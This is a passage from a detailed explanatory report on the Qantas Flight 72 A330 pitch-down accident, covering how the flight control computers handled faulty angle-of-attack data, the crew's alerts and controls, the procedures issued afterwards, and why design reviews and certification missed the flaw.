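During the second pitch-down, FCPC 2 had a pitch fault and FCPC 3 failed again. FCPC 1 then became master again, but its earlier pitch fault prevented it from acting as master in normal law. The aircraft therefore changed to alternate law and stayed in it for the rest of the flight.

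The checks detected a difference between the channels but did not identify the AOA value as false. They also came too late to prevent the first pitch-down. FCPC 1 registered its fault about 2 seconds after the movement began, when the nose-down command was ending anyway. The computers that took over were using data from the same three ADIRUs.

Tests after the flight found nothing relevant to the pitch-downs in any of the three FCPCs, and the ATSB's interim report concluded that the fault messages resulted from the pitch-downs. FCPC 3 failed a lightning protection test, but Airbus said this was unrelated.

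The faults also disabled automatic trim, which adjusts the horizontal stabiliser so that the elevators don't have to stay deflected for long periods. It is usually available in alternate law, but only the three FCPCs could perform it. After the second pitch-down, FCPC 1 and FCPC 2 had pitch faults and FCPC 3 had failed, so the captain had to trim the aircraft manually.

The pilots' concern about a third pitch-down was reasonable, even though none occurred, because alternate law did not rule one out. The ATSB concluded that there was limited potential for several pitch-downs of the same size, because the computers' fault detection would be expected to trigger alternate law after two. However, anti pitch-up compensation was still available, and the recorder showed AOA spikes of 50.6° until 0452:37, more than seven minutes after the second pitch-down. It therefore appears that another badly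 timed pair of spikes could have caused up to 6° of nose-down elevator while the aircraft was still flying fast enough.

### Tests near the ground

A sudden loss of several hundred feet is survivable from 37,000 ft but could be fatal during an approach. The operating conditions of the two functions reduced this risk. Anti pitch-up compensation operated only at Mach 0.65 or above with the landing gear and flaps retracted, so it would not realistically operate during final approach or just after take-off. Only high AOA protection, which commanded a smaller elevator movement, could still act in those phases.

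Below 500 ft, high AOA protection could activate only after the working AOA had been above the threshold for 2 seconds. The ATSB reasoned that repeated spikes could not activate it below that height, because an FCPC would reject the ADR part of an ADIRU if one of its spikes lasted more than 1 second.

This reasoning leaves out the rate limit. In Flight 72's first pitch-down, the rate limit kept the working value above the threshold for 1.8 seconds, although the spike lasted less than 1 second. In the second event, the sidestick had no effect for 2.8 seconds.

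The margin would probably be larger near the ground, because the threshold is higher at low speed. The A330 can normally fly at an AOA of up to 10°, so the threshold at low speed must be above that, and the working value would fall below it sooner. The ATSB's conclusion may well be correct, but the 1-second limit on a spike does not establish it.

Above 500 ft, the protection could act immediately. Airbus therefore simulated false activations just above that height, at typical approach speeds and involving only high AOA protection. The aircraft lost less than 100 ft when the pilots did not respond, and much less when they did. The autopilot disconnected, but the pilots easily recovered control.

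The pilots in these tests were told to respond, so they may have reacted faster than a crew taken by surprise. The test with no response is a better guide to a slow reaction, and it showed a limited loss of height even when nobody touched the sidestick. Neither result rules out harm from overcorrection. The ATSB acknowledged that a crew could overreact to a large nose-down command and expose people in the cabin to stronger accelerations.

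## What the pilots were told and what they could switch off

The pilots could have cut off ADIRU 1's air data, including the AOA values that triggered the elevator movements, with a pushbutton on the overhead panel. They did not press it, and they received no instruction to do so before either pitch-down. They received dozens of alerts in the two minutes before the first pitch-down, but the only message that identified a fault in ADIRU 1 referred to its inertial part.

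### Two minutes of alerts

When the autopilot disconnected at 0440:28, an alarm sounded for 3 seconds until the crew cancelled it. The first caution chime followed at 0440:33, the first overspeed warning at 0440:37 and the first stall warning at 0440:45. By the time the nose dropped at 0442:27, the cockpit voice recorder had picked up at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, or about one alert every 3 seconds.

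A full stall warning is a synthetic voice calling "stall" twice, followed by the sound of a cricket. On this flight it never played in full, and sometimes it cut out before the first word. The overspeed warning, a repeating chime, never got past the second chime. Together the warnings indicated that the aircraft was both close to a stall and flying too fast, but the first officer's display showed nothing unusual.

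The displays were a better clue. The captain's display normally used ADIRU 1 and the first officer's used ADIRU 2, while the standby instruments measured airspeed and altitude through their own probe and ports. Only the captain's readings were fluctuating, so he could tell which instruments to distrust, but not which data the flight control computers were using.

At 0441:12 the crew engaged the second autopilot, which relied mainly on ADIRU 2, and it began to bring the aircraft back from 37,180 ft to 37,000 ft. The captain disconnected it about 15 seconds later, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. The ATSB found no problem with the other two airspeed sources, so the autopilot could probably have stayed on. Leaving it on would not have corrected the AOA data, however, because the autopilot moves the control surfaces through the same FCPCs.

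### The messages on the ECAM

The ECAM had seven lines for warnings and cautions. It listed the most serious first and, within each level, the newest first. Any required actions appeared under the message. Each message disappeared when its fault cleared and reappeared if the fault came back.

This arrangement suits faults that last, but ADIRU 1's faults came and went, so the list kept changing. After the second pitch-down, the pilots could no longer work through it. They also could not silence the caution chimes, and they told the ATSB that the constant alerts were a significant distraction.

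These are the indications that had appeared by 0441, according to the aircraft's maintenance records:

| Indication | Cause |
|---|---|
| AUTO FLT AP OFF | Data from ADIRU 1 differed from the other units' data, so autopilot 1 disconnected |
| NAV IR 1 FAULT | ADIRU 1 had probably detected the fault in its own inertial part |
| NAV GPS 1 FAULT and NAV GPS 2 FAULT | False fault data from ADIRU 1 |
| NAV GPWS FAULT and NAV GPWS TERR DET FAULT | The ground proximity warning system, which was connected only to ADIRU 1, had lost its data |
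| NAV FM/GPS POS DISAGREE | The position based on inertial data no longer matched the GPS position |
| A.ICE L CAPT STAT HEAT | False fault data about the heater of an air pressure port |
| Map flag on the captain's navigation display | Loss of heading information |

Two more messages, about the automatic brakes and the alignment of the inertial units, came at 0442. The records give only the minute, so these messages could have appeared just before or just after the first pitch-down.

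All of these messages came from one faulty unit, but they looked like separate problems with navigation, ground proximity warnings and heating. None required urgent action or concerned the flight controls. The FCPCs' internal checks had found no fault, because both channels of each computer were getting matching results. The first flight control messages appeared only after the pitch-down made those results diverge.

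The stall warnings came closest to alerting the pilots to the danger. In normal law, the warning sounded when AOA exceeded 23°, so spikes of 50.6° set it off. The same false data would soon move the elevators. But to predict a pitch-down from the warnings, the pilots would have needed to know how the FCPCs chose their working AOA, including a flaw that Airbus had not yet found.

An AOA display, which the A330 and most other airliners lack, might have made the fault easier to recognise. If each pilot had had a display of the AOA from his own ADIRU, the captain's would have shown a jump to an impossible angle while the other stayed at about 2°. The displays still would not have shown whether the FCPCs were rejecting the bad value. The only ECAM message that mentioned AOA during the flight appeared at 0508 and was a false report about the sensor's heater.

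### Why no message named the air data part

A NAV ADR 1 FAULT message would have told the crew to switch the captain's air data source to ADIRU 3 and turn off ADR 1. According to the ATSB, this message could arise in three ways:

- ADIRU 1 could detect a fault in itself.
- The flight warning system, which generates the ECAM messages, could detect that ADIRU 1 had stopped sending data.
- Another ADIRU could detect a problem with ADIRU 1's air data.

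ADIRU 1 did not report the air data fault itself because its built-in tests did not cover that kind of fault. For almost a minute from 0440:41, it intermittently flagged altitude or airspeed as invalid, but no air data message followed. It labelled most of its false air data as valid, and it never stopped transmitting for long enough to trigger a message from the flight warning system.

ADIRUs 2 and 3 detected a problem almost immediately. At about 0440:30, both recorded that altitude or airspeed data from ADIRU 1 was not arriving at the proper rate. But the system classed this as a fault with no effect on the aircraft's operation, so the record stayed in the units' memories and the pilots did not see it.

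The FCPCs could not produce the NAV ADR 1 FAULT message. They had recorded a problem with both parts of ADIRU 1 at 0440, but a computer that detected bad data from another unit reported it to the maintenance system. Airbus relied mainly on units to detect their own faults and alert the crew. Even if an FCPC had rejected ADR 1 completely, this would not have produced the message.

This matters little when the FCPC has stopped using the faulty unit, because the pilots then don't need to protect the flight controls from it. On Flight 72, the FCPCs had recorded a fault in ADIRU 1 but were still using its AOA data. The pilots had a control that could have stopped this, but they had no information showing that they needed to use it.

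### What each control changed

| Control | What it governed | Use on Flight 72 | Could it keep AOA 1 out of the FCPCs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT HDG switch | Source of attitude and heading for the captain's displays | Set to ADIRU 3 at 0443:45 | No |
| AIR DATA switch | Source of airspeed and altitude for the captain's displays | Left in its normal position | No |
| IR 1 pushbutton | Inertial part of ADIRU 1 | No sign that the crew used it | No |
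| ADR 1 pushbutton | Air data part of ADIRU 1 | Left on | Yes |
| ADIRU 1 mode selector | Power to the whole unit | Left on | Yes |
| PRIM 3 pushbutton | FCPC 3 | Reset at 0444:31, switched off at 0520 | No |

According to the ATSB, the two source switches selected which ADIRU supplied a pilot's displays. They did not change the data used for flight control, because all three ADIRUs supplied every FCPC. If the captain had moved the AIR DATA switch to ADIRU 3, his airspeed and altitude readings would have steadied, but the FCPCs would still have received the AOA 1 spikes. The flight data recorder would also have stored AOA 3 instead of AOA 1, leaving investigators with less evidence of the fault.

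The crew moved the ATT HDG switch because the ECAM listed this action under NAV IR 1 FAULT. The second pitch-down came 83 seconds later. Some versions of that ECAM procedure also included a step to switch off the inertial part, but the ATSB found no sign that this step appeared on Flight 72. That step would not have helped with the pitch-downs, since AOA came from the air data part.

Switching off ADR 1 would have removed the faulty AOA source. The FCPCs would then have used AOA 2 and AOA 3, and nothing would have triggered either nose-down function. Most of the false stall and overspeed warnings would probably have stopped too. The crew would have lost little, as the aircraft would still have had two working air data sources and the captain could have switched his display to one of them.

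Turning the mode selector to OFF would have cut power to the entire ADIRU. According to the ATSB, the unit behaved abnormally until it shut down, and it worked normally once it had power again. But restarting it in flight would not have been a simple fix, because the inertial part has to establish its starting position while the aircraft is stationary on the ground.

A NAV ADR 1 FAULT message appeared at 0513, half an hour after the first pitch-down. ADIRU 3 sent it as a result of the ATT HDG switch. Once ADIRU 3 was supplying the captain's attitude and heading, it was also using ADR 1 as its main source of air data, so the system treated a problem with that data as more serious.

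By then the pilots were dealing with a scrolling list, and investigators could not establish how long the message stayed on the screen. The fault light beside the ADR 1 pushbutton remained off because only ADIRU 1 could turn it on. On the 2006 flight with the same faulty unit, the crew saw that light and switched off ADR 1 after about 30 minutes.

### Working with the remaining information

After the first pitch-down, the ECAM displayed a fault in PRIM 3 and an instruction to switch that computer off and on again. The crew completed the reset at 0444:31, which returned the computer to service but did not correct the AOA data. The second pitch-down began 37 seconds later. A separate message about PRIM 1's pitch control required no action, and the crew were looking at the flight control page on the ECAM when the nose dropped again.

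Automatic trim stopped working after the second pitch-down. It usually works in alternate law, so the crew thought the aircraft was in direct law, although the ECAM had shown an alternate law message. The message to trim manually would not have appeared, because at that time it worked only in direct law. Airbus corrected this in a design standard certified in 2011.

The flight displays should also have shown amber crosses to indicate the loss of normal law. The pilots did not remember seeing any, but Airbus knew of no technical reason why the crosses would not have appeared. The crew's mistake about the control law does not seem to have affected their decisions. They still planned for another pitch-down, and the captain descended cautiously in wide left-hand orbits, keeping the speed below 330 knots.

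At 0456 the first officer made a satellite phone call to the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney, who could read the fault messages the aircraft was sending automatically. At 0510 they told the crew that ADIRU 1 seemed to be common to the messages, but that some of the information about elevator control conflicted. They did not recommend any action then, but later suggested switching off PRIM 3 if the crew thought it appropriate. The crew did so at 0520, but the messages and warnings continued.

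Maintenance staff had identified the common source of the faults but recommended switching off a computer that was receiving data from that source. Recommending that the crew turn off ADR 1 would have been more useful. But the first officer called long after both pitch-downs, so turning it off could only have reduced the remaining risk.

The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate. The crew arguably had a reason to switch off ADR 1 earlier, since it supplied the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, which were visibly wrong. But they had two minutes, with an alert every few seconds, and no indication that the fault could move the elevators. They also had to consider that switching off equipment might remove something they needed. The captain was already using other instruments to avoid the false readings, which was enough for flying the aircraft manually.

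### The captain's account

The captain, Kevin Sullivan, was a former US Navy fighter pilot. According to the Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72*, he pulled back on the sidestick during the first pitch-down, felt no response and let go. He worried that if control suddenly returned while he was pulling, the aircraft might pitch up and stall. In his book *No Man's Land*, Sullivan (2019) connects this decision with his military training, which had taught him to neutralise the controls when an aircraft did not respond.

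The flight recorder data support Sullivan's account that he pulled back and got no immediate response. His reasons for letting go come from his own testimony. He didn't know why the sidestick had no effect or whether it would start working again, so even the obvious correction seemed risky.

Sullivan also criticised pilots' preparation. In The Telegraph's *Pilot Tells of Moment 'Psycho' Flight Computer Made Plane Nosedive 1,000 Feet*, he recalled that nothing in the A330 conversion course had suggested such a failure could happen. He said the crew had to work out how to land outside established procedures, but the ATSB stated that all the relevant procedures were available through the ECAM. Both statements can be true, because the ECAM had procedures for individual faults but did not link the inertial fault to a need to switch off air data.

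Investigators found that the FCPCs had followed their programmed rules using false data, though Sullivan described the aircraft as going "completely haywire". He said the experience had left him with post-traumatic stress disorder. According to RNZ's *Captain Kevin Sully Sullivan* (2019), he continued flying for another eight years.

### Procedures after the accident

On 14 October 2008, a week after the accident, Airbus sent operators a notice with a new procedure. A copy posted on a pilots' forum, *A330 in-flight incident* (2008), gives its steps for a fault in one inertial part, or for a red attitude warning on a pilot's display:

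1. Switch off the affected IR part.
2. Switch off the ADR part of the same ADIRU.
3. If ADIRU 3 is unaffected, use it to supply attitude and heading for that pilot's displays.
4. Use ADIRU 3 to supply that pilot's air data as well.
5. Leave the mode selector in NAV.

The second step was the important change because, on Flight 72, the inertial fault had produced a message within seconds, while the air data fault had not. Under the new procedure, pilots therefore switched off both parts in response to an inertial fault. They could lose a healthy air data source if only the inertial part had failed, but the procedure did not depend on ADIRU 1 detecting its own air data fault.

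The selector stayed in NAV, which kept the unit powered while its data was disconnected, so the crew could bring it back if they had disconnected the wrong one. Airbus's notice applied this procedure to A330s and A340s with the same type of Northrop Grumman ADIRU.

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2008), issued on 19 November and effective two days later. The directive required crews to switch off both the IR and ADR parts and leave the selector in NAV. It also covered simultaneous faults in two inertial parts. In that case the aircraft would be in alternate law, and the crew had to avoid using the speed brakes and, if the centre of gravity was too far aft, move fuel forward.

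A second directive followed on 18 December, after EASA received a report that the OFF light did not come on when a crew pressed the IR and ADR pushbuttons. According to EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2009), the revised procedure required pilots to cut power to the ADIRU if the light stayed off, but they could leave the unit powered if it came on.

### A crew uses the procedure

On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 was flying from Perth to Singapore at 36,000 ft when its ADIRU 1 began to fail in the same way. The autopilot disconnected after about 4 seconds, and the crew saw many constantly changing messages. They followed the new procedure and shut down the ADR part of the unit 28 seconds after the failure began. The flight controls were not affected.

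At the same point on Flight 72, the first pitch-down was still more than 90 seconds away, so switching off ADR 1 that quickly would have prevented both pitch-downs. But the December flight alone does not show that the procedure prevented a pitch-down, because the 2006 crew had left the faulty air data on for far longer without any effect on the flight controls.

The procedure worked less well on the inertial part, which kept sending data after the crew tried to switch it off. The ATSB says this led to another revision of the procedure. EASA's third directive does not identify the flight, but it describes the same problem, in which the OFF light could come on while the inertial part kept sending false data. Pilots therefore could not rely on the light to confirm that the unit was isolated.

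Under the third directive, issued on 15 January 2009 and effective four days later, crews no longer had to rely on the light. After switching off both parts, they now had to turn the mode selector to OFF in every case, which cut power to the ADIRU. The original instruction had been to leave the selector in NAV. Crews then selected other sources for the displays as needed. They could no longer easily recover a unit they had switched off by mistake, but they could be more confident that a faulty one would stop transmitting.

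The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the same procedure in its *Airworthiness Directives* (2009), which took effect on 5 March. Operators had 14 days from then to add Airbus's revision to their flight manuals. The agency adopted the rule without the usual public comment period, citing the risk of high pilot workload and possible loss of control.

These procedures reduced the time during which false AOA data could reach the FCPCs, but they could not rule out a pitch-down before the crew acted. The first recorded AOA spike on Flight 72 came 8 seconds after ADIRU 1 began to fail, and the harmful sequence took little more than a second. Even the December crew, who had a procedure written for this failure, took 28 seconds to act. Removing the remaining risk required a change to the FCPC software.

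## Why design reviews, testing and certification did not find the flaw

Airbus added the FCPCs' rule for taking a new AOA value at the end of a memorisation period to its original A330 and A340 design after a problem on a test flight in December 1991. The revised software passed reviews, simulations, a safety assessment and certification, but almost 16 years went by before anyone learned that a single faulty ADIRU could make the aircraft pitch down.

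### A fix for a different problem

Airbus applied for certification of the A330 and A340 in June 1988. Regulators certified the A320, the first civil aircraft with a full-authority electrical flight control system, the same year. Airbus reused as much of the A320's design as it could, to save work and keep its aircraft similar. According to the ATSB, the first A330/A340 algorithm for angle of attack (AOA) was the same as the A320's and had no memorisation period. Airbus required the aircraft to behave acceptably during a runaway of one of the three AOA values.

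Reviews, simulations and early safety work gave no reason to change this version. Later, on an A340 test flight, the AOA 2 and AOA 3 sensors on one side of the aircraft temporarily gave wrong values, while AOA 1 on the other side was correct. The computers rejected the ADR part of ADIRU 1, although it was the only unit with the correct value.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm, adding the 1.2-second memorisation period and several other features. This let the FCPCs disregard a brief disturbance, but it also introduced the flaw, which was in the return from a memorised value to current ones, a step the A320 algorithm didn't have.

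| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | Airbus completes its preliminary safety assessment of the flight control system |
| December 1991 | An A340 test flight reveals the problem with the first AOA algorithm |
| 1991–1992 | Airbus redesigns the algorithm |
| September 1992 | The ADIRU's manufacturer issues its safety analysis |
| November 1992 | Airbus completes the final safety assessment |
| December 1992 | French authorities certify the first A340 |
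| October 1993 | French authorities certify the first A330 |

Six months before the flight that prompted the redesign, Airbus had finished the preliminary assessment, the stage at which analysts look for ways a proposed design could fail while it is still fairly easy to change. Airbus assessed, simulated and tested the new algorithm under its normal procedures, and there is no evidence that it rushed them. But the change came late, and engineers made it with one particular problem in mind.

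The change to the angle-of-attack (AOA) algorithm probably received little attention from outside Airbus. EASA, which took over European certification in 2003, told the ATSB that an authority would not generally look closely at such a change unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem. Manufacturers usually presented only the final design. The French authority received data from a final safety assessment of more than 2,000 pages, and the AOA algorithm was a small part of the system it covered.

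### What the tests could show

Airbus wrote the system's functional requirements in a formal graphic language, in which every symbol had an exact definition. It could therefore generate much of the software automatically and simulate the design before building any equipment. One simulation tool linked the control laws to a model of the aircraft's movement. Another simulated the whole flight control system, and engineers could change several hundred of its inputs, including data from the ADIRUs.

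Once the computers were built, Airbus tested them on benches, in a flight simulator and on an "iron bird", a ground rig with the aircraft's systems installed and powered. It then flew test aircraft that recorded more than 10,000 flight control parameters.

Verification checks that a product meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements are right. A formal language and automatic coding greatly help with verification, but the FCPCs on Flight 72 did what their specification required, so even perfect verification would not have caught the flaw. The ATSB noted wide agreement among experts that when software contributes to an accident, the code has usually followed a faulty design correctly.

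The tests of the new AOA algorithm covered the situation from the December 1991 flight. Airbus also repeated earlier tests to check that the change had not broken anything that already worked. It told the ATSB that it had considered single-ADIRU failures, including a runaway and AOA spikes, and had concluded that the algorithm could withstand all of them. However, it had missed the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

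Airbus said that nobody could test every combination of inputs to such a complex system. That is true of the whole flight control system, but the AOA algorithm on its own is a much smaller problem. The FCPCs read AOA 25 times a second, so a memorisation period lasts 30 readings, and a spike short enough to avoid rejection lasts at most 24. For a given size of spike, one could try every length of the first spike, every starting point for the second within the memorisation period and every length of the second:

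24 × 30 × 24 = 17,280 combinations

Many combinations of two spikes in the angle-of-attack data would have made the flight computers use a false value. A computer could have tested these combinations fairly easily, but somebody first had to think of trying two spikes. The ATSB considered it unrealistic to expect such a test unless engineers had already identified the potential problem. Testing with random sequences of spikes might have exposed the flaw even if nobody had suspected it.

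### The safety assessment

Aircraft manufacturers assess safety in stages, usually with analysts who did not design the system. A functional hazard assessment lists what the system does, how each function could fail and how serious the effect would be. The more serious the effect, the less often the failure is allowed to occur. A preliminary system safety assessment then examines whether the proposed design can meet that limit, and a final assessment is meant to show that the finished system does.

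Analysts mainly use two methods to connect failures with their effects. In a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they have failure rates for the components, they can then calculate how often the event should occur. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from a component, list the ways it can fail and work forward to the consequences.

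Airbus's analysts listed four conditions for AOA: a loss of data, a loss of redundancy, a value that was too high and one that was too low. They gave a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" as one consequence of a value that was too high. Airbus had therefore foreseen the type of event that occurred on Flight 72, but not that one ADIRU could cause it.

The analysts found that this outcome could occur only if two ADR parts sent wrong angle-of-attack values at the same time. Using failure rates from the ADIRU manufacturers, they calculated the probability as less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

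Requiring two failures makes the calculated probability very small. The manufacturer of the LTN-101, the ADIRU model on Flight 72, calculated that a unit would have an undetected failure of its air data or inertial part 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. If failures are independent, the chance that two particular units fail in the same hour is the square of this, about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With three possible pairs, the total is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This simplified calculation is not Airbus's own, but its result is also below one in a billion.

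A failure in either ADIRU 1 or ADIRU 2 alone could expose the flaw. The same manufacturer estimated that undetected failures that let a unit's AOA output take any value would occur 0.11 times per million flight hours. The combined rate for the two units is therefore 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 220 times Airbus's target. Most of these failures would not produce spikes with the timing needed to trigger the flaw, so the true risk was presumably much lower. The fault tree did not include this route because the analysts had not identified it. If it had, they would have had to show that fewer than 1 in 220 of these failures led to a pitch-down.

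### The missing failure mode

For its failure analysis, the LTN-101's manufacturer divided each module of the unit into its smallest functional circuits. It took failure rates for the parts from a US military handbook, then worked out what each failure would do and whether the unit's own tests would detect it. The analysis, like most of its kind, considered hardware failures one at a time. It did not identify any that would produce frequent spikes in the unit's output.

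Airbus had also asked for the rates of ten kinds of wrong output, such as a frozen or drifting value, for 53 parameters. One of the ten was "indeterminate output", in which a value could be anything. Spikes fit that description, but so do many other faults. Airbus's specification did not distinguish between lasting and intermittent errors, and the manufacturer did not discuss frequent spikes. The distinction was crucial because the FCPCs could deal with a lasting error in one unit but not with every intermittent one.

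Airbus and the ADIRU's manufacturer also each had only part of the information they needed. Airbus was responsible for connecting the ADIRUs to other systems, so its specification did not state how those systems would use the data. The manufacturer therefore had no reason to look for spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus knew about the 1.2 seconds but did not know that an ADIRU could send dozens of spikes on one flight. It knew that AOA spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few, if any, on each, so repeated spikes did not seem worth examining.

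Airbus assumed that the algorithm could withstand any problem with a single ADIRU, but the ATSB found no formal statement of this assumption in the specification or the safety assessment. The ATSB doubted that writing it down would have led to more analysis. That may be too generous, because a written claim about any failure of one unit gives reviewers a reason to look for a counterexample, and they would not have needed to know how a real ADIRU might produce it.

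The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through all types of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially in the transitions between modes. It accepted that this would be difficult for a whole flight control system, but considered it more justifiable for a small change or a safety-critical function. It could not establish how far Airbus had done this, because nearly 20 years had passed.

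After the accident, Airbus reviewed the FCPCs' algorithms for other ADIRU data and found minor weaknesses in several of them, which mattered only if one ADIRU was already out of use. Airbus's engineers could evidently find flaws of this kind once they knew what input to consider.

### How severity limits the allowed probability

The certification rule for aircraft systems, JAR 25.1309 in Europe, required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". It allowed failures with lesser effects to be more frequent. European guidance turned this into a scale, shown here with shortened definitions.

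| Effect | Definition | Highest acceptable level | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or fatalities | Extremely improbable | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or serious injury or death for a relatively small proportion of occupants | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, a crew less able to cope, or injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
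| Minor | Slight effects without injuries | Probable | Above 10⁻⁵ |

Airbus's analysts had used engineering judgement to class an uncontrollable pitch-down as hazardous, so the certification rule allowed it up to once in 10 million flight hours. Airbus told the ATSB that its own target was less than once in a billion flight hours.

Flight 72 fits the hazardous class, as 12 of the 315 people on board, or just under 4 per cent, had serious injuries. But the class also depends on how much harm the failure could cause on other flights. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to the loss of an aircraft or a large number of deaths, mainly because the pitch-downs were limited in size and number and had less effect near the ground. It added that more people would have been wearing seat belts during climb or descent, when the seat-belt sign would have been on. It acknowledged,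 however, that injuries could have been worse if the cabin crew had been using service carts.

This is a reasonable judgement, though the definitions leave some room for argument. The top two classes both include deaths, so one or two deaths from a loose cart might not have settled which class applied. After the accident, Airbus and the regulator confirmed the hazardous classification.

If the pitch-down had been classified as catastrophic, the aircraft would not have met Airbus's objective that no single failure should have a catastrophic result, because only one ADIRU had failed on Flight 72. The observed rate of pitch-downs would also have been well above the limit of one in a billion for catastrophic events.

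### One event in 28 million hours

The ATSB estimated the rate from the fleet's service record. A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours by the end of 2009 with one such accident:

1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This rate is about a third of the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous effect, and the ATSB concluded that the aircraft's record was consistent with the requirement. The rate counts the two pitch-downs as one event, which is sensible because they came from the same fault on the same flight.

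A single event says little about the underlying rate, however. If rare events occur independently and the expected number is m, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

Here m is the true rate multiplied by 28 million hours. The table shows how compatible different rates are with the fleet's record.

| True rate per flight hour | Expected events | Chance of one or none | Chance of at least one |
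|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (Airbus's target) | 0.028 | Over 99.9% | 2.8% |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ (observed) | 1.0 | 74% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁷ (limit for a hazardous effect) | 2.8 | 23% | 94% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ (twice the limit) | 5.6 | 2.4% | 99.6% |

The usual 95 per cent interval excludes rates that would give less than a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one event, and rates that would give less than a 2.5 per cent chance of one or none. For one observed event, this puts m between about 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by 28 million hours gives a rate between 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, about a 220-fold range. The true rate could therefore have been twice the legal limit, or low enough to just meet Airbus's own target, although the accident would then have been very unlikely.

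Even a service record with no such events would have proved little about how rare they were. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours without an event, slightly more than the A330 and A340 had flown in 17 years. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion hours.

The estimated failure rate also depends on which aircraft are counted. All the known spike failures involved the LTN-101, which was in about 44 per cent of A330s and A340s at the end of 2008. If those aircraft had flown 44 per cent of the hours, their rate would be one event in 12.3 million hours, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is close to the limit. Their true share of hours could be quite different, but a fleet-wide average probably understates the risk on aircraft with this unit.

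### Do probabilities suit design errors?

Airbus and the ATSB both concluded, by very different methods, that the aircraft met its requirement. In 1992 Airbus calculated a probability from a list of failure combinations that left out the one behind the Flight 72 accident. In 2011 the ATSB counted accidents and found that the omission had rarely caused harm. Neither result shows that the design was sound, and the ATSB still called the flaw "very undesirable" and a significant threat to those on board.

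Manufacturers can estimate failure probabilities reasonably well for parts that wear out or break at random, because they can measure how often similar parts have failed. A design error, however, is present in every aircraft from the first day and has the same effect whenever the right conditions arise, so its failure rate is the rate at which those conditions occur. On the A330, this depended on how often ADIRUs sent spikes, which could change with a new batch of components even if the FCPCs stayed the same.

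Engineers cannot estimate how often a design error will matter until they find it, because they don't know which conditions to count. Once they find it, they can usually correct it, and the estimate mostly helps them decide how urgently to do so.

Regulators knew about this limitation when Airbus designed the A330. *AC 25.1309-1*, an early advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described structured analysis as a supplement to the judgement of the FAA's certification staff, not a replacement for it. The 1988 revision, *AC 25.1309-1A*, explained that the numerical ranges came from historical data on accidents and incidents caused by failures. As the ATSB points out, the revision also stated that these methods did not apply directly to software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development.

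For software, regulators accepted evidence of a disciplined development process, with stricter demands for more critical functions. The industry standard of the time, DO-178A, had three levels, and both the FCPC and ADIRU software had to meet the highest. But DO-178A warned that a disciplined software process might not be enough for a full-authority fly-by-wire system, which could need other safeguards in its design. The A330 had such safeguards, but both channels of each FCPC had the same flawed requirement.

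The scale is still useful because it directs the most effort to the failures with the worst effects and requires manufacturers to justify their redundancy. Airbus noted that modern aircraft with more complex systems have a lower accident rate than earlier generations, and the ATSB found no salient evidence that software-based flight controls had fallen short of appropriate safety levels. But a figure such as 10⁻⁹ covers only the failure combinations that analysts listed, and it does not measure how complete that list is.

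### Lessons for manufacturers and later guidance

The ATSB drew these lessons for manufacturers of new safety-critical systems:

- Expect ADIRUs and similar units to produce patterns of bad data that nobody has seen before.
- Do not rely on an FMEA to identify every way in which complex equipment can fail.
- For safety-critical functions, examine the effects of different inputs in each mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes.
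- Have such units check the results of each key stage of data processing.
- Consider the risk that high-energy particles will disturb densely packed electronic circuits, and design for it.
- Record every reported problem with a safety-critical unit, even if nobody removes the unit from the aircraft.
- Keep batch details for key components where practicable.

The third of these applies most directly to the AOA algorithm, but current methods give analysts limited help with it. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose work the ATSB cites, has argued that people use fault trees mainly to calculate probabilities, whereas most errors in hazard analysis come from failing to foresee how a hazard could arise. A 2006 NASA research report, which the ATSB also cites, found that different engineers often produce substantially different fault trees for the same system.

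Some standards improved soon after Airbus finished the design. DO-178B, published in the month the A340 received its certificate, advised developers to determine how incoming data could fail, especially complex digital data from another system, but did not specify which kinds of failure to consider. In 1996 the engineering society SAE published ARP4754, which recommended that manufacturers state their assumptions explicitly and support them with data. That advice applies directly to Airbus's unwritten assumption about single ADIRU failures. A companion document, ARP4761, described the safety assessment methods in detail, and Airbus issued its own manual for system designers in the same year.

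The ATSB reviewed a sample of guidance manuals and checklists and found many references to checking inputs and to intermittent faults, but none that appeared to mention repeated spikes in data. Engineers who follow such general advice still have to think of the particular case themselves. Airbus has since changed its designers' manual to take account of the patterns of bad data it learned about from Flight 72.

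The FAA has also revised its own guidance. It prepared *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* in December 2022, and the later *AC 25.1309-1B* has separate sections on integrated systems and on justifying assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques.

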